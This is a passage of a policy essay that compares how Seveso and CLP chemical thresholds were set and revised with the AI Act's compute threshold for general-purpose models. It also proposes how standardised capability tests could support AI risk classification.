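| Old group | New CLP category | Old limits | New limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very toxic, most poisonous part | Category 1, any route | 5 and 20 t | 5 and 20 t |
| Very toxic, the rest | Category 2, any route | 5 and 20 t | 50 and 200 t |
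| Toxic | Category 2, any route, or Category 3 by inhalation | 50 and 200 t | 50 and 200 t |
| Toxic | Category 3, only by mouth or skin | 50 and 200 t | Usually none |

The lower-tier limit for the poison with a lethal dose of 10 milligrams rose from 5 tonnes to 50, although the poison was as toxic as before. A note to the annex makes an exception to the last row. A Category 3 poison that is toxic by mouth still falls under Seveso if there isn't enough evidence to classify it for skin contact or inhalation.

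The adopted text is closest to an option that counted Category 3 poisons only if they were toxic by inhalation. The European Commission expected that option to remove 415 of about 10,000 sites from Seveso and add 10. It had preferred an option that also counted toxicity by skin contact, which would have brought in 221 sites. The Commission had warned that both options could slightly lower protection. In the directive's preamble, the European Parliament and Council state that the new annex should keep protection at least as high as before.

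### Heavy fuel oil

In 2010 the Commission assumed that CLP would put heavy fuel oil in Aquatic Chronic 2, the second most serious class for long-term harm to aquatic life, which would have meant limits of 200 and 500 tonnes. According to the explanatory note in the Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Control of Major Accident Hazards Involving Dangerous Substances) (Amendment) Regulations* (2013), the oil was instead classified as "Very Toxic to Aquatic Organisms", which meant limits of 100 and 200 tonnes. Lawmakers avoided these limits by listing heavy fuel oil among the petroleum products, at 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes.

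Suppose a cement works has a tank with 1,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and no other dangerous substances.

| Classification | Limits | Share of lower-tier limit | Share of upper-tier limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquatic Chronic 2, as assumed in 2010 | 200 and 500 t | 5 | 2 |
| Very toxic to aquatic life | 100 and 200 t | 10 | 5 |
| Petroleum product | 2,500 and 25,000 t | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The oil in the tank would put the cement works in the upper tier under either environmental class, but not even in the lower tier if it counts as a petroleum product. SHP Online, a health and safety news site, gives the same change in limits for Britain, with the lower-tier limit rising 25-fold from 100 to 2,500 tonnes and the upper-tier limit 125-fold from 200 to 25,000 tonnes.

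The new classification had already brought heavy fuel oil under Seveso II, and Seveso III would not apply in full until June 2015. The European Parliament and Council therefore used Article 30 of Seveso III to amend Seveso II, adding "(d) heavy fuel oils" to the petroleum heading. The change took effect in February 2014, more than a year before the rest of Seveso III.

The preamble doesn't explain this choice. According to one recital, the move to CLP may have "unwanted effects", but the recital doesn't mention heavy fuel oil, and the remedy it describes is the procedure for excluding a substance altogether. The reasons are in other documents. The European Commission thought the environmental limits would probably bring large energy users, such as power plants and cement producers, under the directive, though it couldn't estimate how many. It preferred the petroleum limits because most storage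 sites held less than those amounts, so hardly anything would change. The Irish government wanted to avoid the "likely and unintended inclusion" of certain sites.

Britain had lobbied for Article 30, according to *Amending COMAH 1999 to align the thresholds for Heavy Fuel Oil* (2013) by the RPC, a committee that reviews the British government's impact assessments. COMAH is the set of regulations that applied Seveso in Britain. The government expected many sites to leave the regime, but described the savings as largely theoretical because inspectors weren't actively enforcing the stricter limits. HSE's *Competent Authority guidance on heavy fuel oil (HFO)* confirms that inspectors would not actively enforce those limits at sites with less than 2,500 tonnes before the law changed. The RPC pointed out that the government had not assessed the environmental effects.

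None of these reasons concerns how much damage a given amount of fuel oil would do in a river. The change is still defensible, because diesel and heating oil already had the higher limits and it would be odd to treat heavy fuel oil much more strictly. But in the environmental sum, 2,500 tonnes of it now count the same as 100 tonnes of an unnamed substance in the same aquatic class. Lawmakers seem to have decided which sites to regulate and then picked limits that left the others out.

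Legislators didn't give every industry what it wanted. Aerosol producers asked for limits of 1,300 and 5,200 tonnes on products containing flammable gases, and got 150 and 500. Bleach makers, whose product CLP had classified more strictly, did better. An industry survey found that the stricter classification could bring 200 or more sites under Seveso. The Commission preferred to keep the resulting limits of 100 and 200 tonnes, but legislators raised them to 200 and 500 tonnes for certain weak mixtures.

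### Lead and nitric acid

Reclassifications have continued since then. In January 2024 the Commission amended 51 entries in the official list of classifications, including those for lead, according to *21. ATP CLP-Regulation*, a page from the solder manufacturer Balver Zinn. As a result, an alloy with at least 0.25% lead is now in Aquatic Chronic 2, and one with at least 2.5% is in Aquatic Chronic 1, the most serious long-term class, according to European Aluminium's *Guidance Note on Lead Environmental Classification* (2024).

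Suppose a foundry stores 300 tonnes of an aluminium alloy that is 0.3% lead. The classification applies to the alloy, so all 300 tonnes count, although they contain only 900 kilograms of lead. The limits for this class are 200 and 500 tonnes, which puts the foundry in the lower tier. If the alloy were 3% lead, the limits would be 100 and 200 tonnes, and the foundry would be in the upper tier. Before 2024, the lead in the same alloy would have added nothing to the foundry's environmental sum.

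It's hard to see how a stack of solid ingots could cause a major accident in a river. The procedure for excluding a substance considers its physical form, so these alloys look like good candidates, but they count toward the thresholds until legislators exclude them.

The classification of nitric acid shows how much can depend on a single study. ECHA records that its risk committee first agreed to put the acid in Category 1 for acute toxicity, where the Seveso limits are 5 and 20 tonnes. Manufacturers objected that the acid's toxicity doesn't rise in proportion to its concentration. In the preamble to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1221* (2015), the European Commission acknowledged new evidence relevant to the committee's recommendation, and it delayed the acute toxicity classification. The industry then ran an inhalation study using a standard OECD method.

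The committee gave a new opinion in June 2018, which the later regulation on EUR-Lex cites. That regulation puts nitric acid of up to 70% strength in Category 3 by inhalation, with limits of 50 and 200 tonnes, ten times those that would have followed from the first proposal. The change still brought some acid into Seveso. For example, a 60% solution is too weak to count as an oxidising liquid, and its previous official classification didn't put it in any Seveso category.

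The Commission can make changes like these without a new Seveso directive, but it can't change the tonnages in Annex I. In 2010 it wanted the power to adapt Annex I by delegated act, but the final directive gives it that power only for Annexes II to VI. For example, the Commission can decide that lead is one of the most serious aquatic hazards, but it can't lower the limit for those hazards from 100 tonnes to 90.

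### Who can move the AI line

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act as technology develops. The Parliament and the Council can object, but they don't have to pass a new law. This should be much faster than amending Seveso's Annex I, where the new limits for ammonium nitrate came more than two years after the Toulouse explosion. But the AI Act has no equivalent of CLP's hazard classes, so the Commission can't use this power to reclassify only the more dangerous kinds of model.

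In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator can properly evaluate only a limited number. A higher threshold would let it focus on the most advanced ones. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would fall below the new threshold. So would GPT-4.5 on the lowest estimate of its training compute, but not on the higher ones. The European threshold would also match those in California and New York.

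A single increase would soon be out of date, so the study describes two ways to keep the threshold current. One ties it to the largest training runs, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. If that run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. This needs little judgement, but developers couldn't be sure of the threshold when they planned a model. A large company could also influence it by choosing what to disclose. If it announced a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, which might free the company's older models from the duties.

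The other way is a regular review, which Erben and colleagues propose holding twice a year with help from technical experts. The reviewers would consider how many models exceed the threshold, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so it roughly doubles every six months, and the reviewers would have to allow for that growth when setting each threshold. Erben and colleagues also suggest publishing a non-binding forecast of future thresholds so that developers can plan. Two delegated acts a year may be optimistic, since the Parliament and the Council need time to object to each one.

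The Commission had not committed to updating the figure when Bertuzzi reported on the question in April 2026, and as of December there seems to have been no public sign of a delegated act to do so.

### Up or down

The growth in training compute is a reason to raise the threshold. If the threshold had risen fourfold a year since 2023, it would have reached 6.4 × 10^26 operations by 2026, so the study's recommendation of 10^26 is quite cautious. But training has also become more efficient, which is a reason to lower the threshold. On the slower of the estimates given earlier for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 needs about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability would have to fall to that figure, about 270 times lower than the study recommends.

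Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the most advanced models rather than a fixed level of capability. Lowering it would bring in many old models, so they would do that only as a last resort and would prefer other rules for abilities that now need little compute. They don't specify which rules, and the AI Act has few that would apply to a small model. Society may also adapt to some of these abilities, for example by using AI to strengthen its defences, which would be another reason to raise the threshold.

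According to the study, compute thresholds would fail completely if developers kept reusing the same base models and improving them with post-training that takes little compute, because capability would rise while total compute hardly changed. The study found no sign of this at the time. GPT-5, which came out a little later, looks like a mild case of it.

Raising the threshold because the regulator has too few staff is defensible, and Erben and colleagues are open about it. As with heavy fuel oil, the number depends on how many cases the authorities want to handle. The number of evaluators the Commission employs does not change the danger from a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations.

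A higher threshold would also remove duties that take little of the regulator's time, such as protecting a model from theft. It would be better to keep those duties at 10^25 and require the most demanding evaluations only above 10^26, much as Seveso requires safety reports only in its upper tier. Article 51(3) seems to let the Commission move the threshold but not split the duties between two thresholds, so this change would probably need new legislation.

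### A shared classification

People arguing about chemicals usually start from an agreed description of the hazard. The proposal to classify lead as an aquatic hazard, for example, relied on a standard test that another laboratory could repeat. Laboratories put a set amount of metal in water, measure how much dissolves over a set time and compare the result with the concentration that harms aquatic life. One test that ECHA describes used 1 milligram of metal per litre for 28 days in slightly acidic water.

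The people who classify a substance don't have to consider what the classification will cost. In the consultation on lead, an Austrian aluminium company warned about the consequences under Seveso III. The reply, published by ECHA, was that socio-economic considerations are irrelevant because they don't make a substance more or less toxic. Legislators can consider costs later, as they did when they raised the limit for heavy fuel oil, and everyone can see that the toxicity classification hasn't changed.

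A shared system doesn't end disputes. In *Commission should postpone decision on lead metal environmental classification* (2022), the International Lead Association accused ECHA's committee of judging lead inconsistently with other metals. It could make this complaint only because the committee had published its reasoning and applied the same criteria to all metals.

AI developers have their own classifications. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in several areas of risk, including cybersecurity. Roughly, a High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ways. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 for help with known kinds and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

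| | CLP | Developers' levels |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | EU legislators, based on a UN system | Each company |
| How the hazard is tested | Often by standard methods | Mostly by the company's choice of methods |
| Who classifies | Manufacturers, unless the EU has set an official classification | The company |
| Who can change the criteria | EU institutions | The company |

These levels are more useful than a FLOP count for deciding what to worry about, because they describe particular kinds of harm, but they aren't ready to support legal thresholds. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 sound similar for biological weapons, but the two companies might not put the same model at the same level. The company that decides the level is also the one that may have to tighten security and delay release if the level is high.

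AI developers could acceptably test their own models if the regulator set the method and could repeat the tests. Chemical companies classify many of their own products. The nitric acid industry ran the study that changed the acid's classification, but it used a method developed by others, and a committee independent of the industry judged the results.

### What the tests would need

Toxicologists summarise many poisons by the dose that kills half the test animals. A comparable figure for AI would be the task difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. The regulator would need a graded set of tasks for each kind of harm, and would have to keep most of them secret so that developers couldn't train for them. For cybersecurity, the tasks could be attacks on isolated test computers. For biology, they would have to be harmless laboratory problems that need similar skills, which are an imperfect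 substitute, just as test animals are for humans.

Two honest laboratories could easily classify the same model differently if their tests have too few tasks. Suppose a model belongs in the High class if it completes at least half the tasks at a certain difficulty, and its true success rate is 45%. It would reach half by luck about 41% of the time in a test with 20 tasks, but only about 9% of the time in a test with 200.

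The method would also have to require testers to turn off the model's refusals, give every model the same tools and allow the same computation per task. Otherwise, a model that makes 500 attempts may look far more dangerous than one that makes a single attempt. For some harms, testers would also need trials comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it, because a test score may not show whether the model helps people who lack expertise.

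Even with good tests, a table of thresholds for AI would differ from Seveso's. Seveso combines a chemical's hazard class, which indicates how dangerous each tonne is, with the number of tonnes. Once tests have shown what a model can do, its training compute adds little, so the table would need a different second measure, perhaps the number of users or whether anyone can download the model. A model at the highest level of capability might have full duties however few people used it, much as Seveso applies to only 150 kilograms of methyl isocyanate. A model at a lower level might have them only above 10,000 business users, the figure the Act already uses for reach. Training compute would still be useful as a first filter.

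Article 51(3) might be a starting point, since it also allows the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators. But an AI classification would go out of date sooner than a chemical one. The study of nitric acid is still accurate, whereas a model that fails a hacking test in January may pass it in June because someone has written better software for it to use. Each classification would therefore need an expiry date, and the laboratories would need enough staff to repeat the tests.
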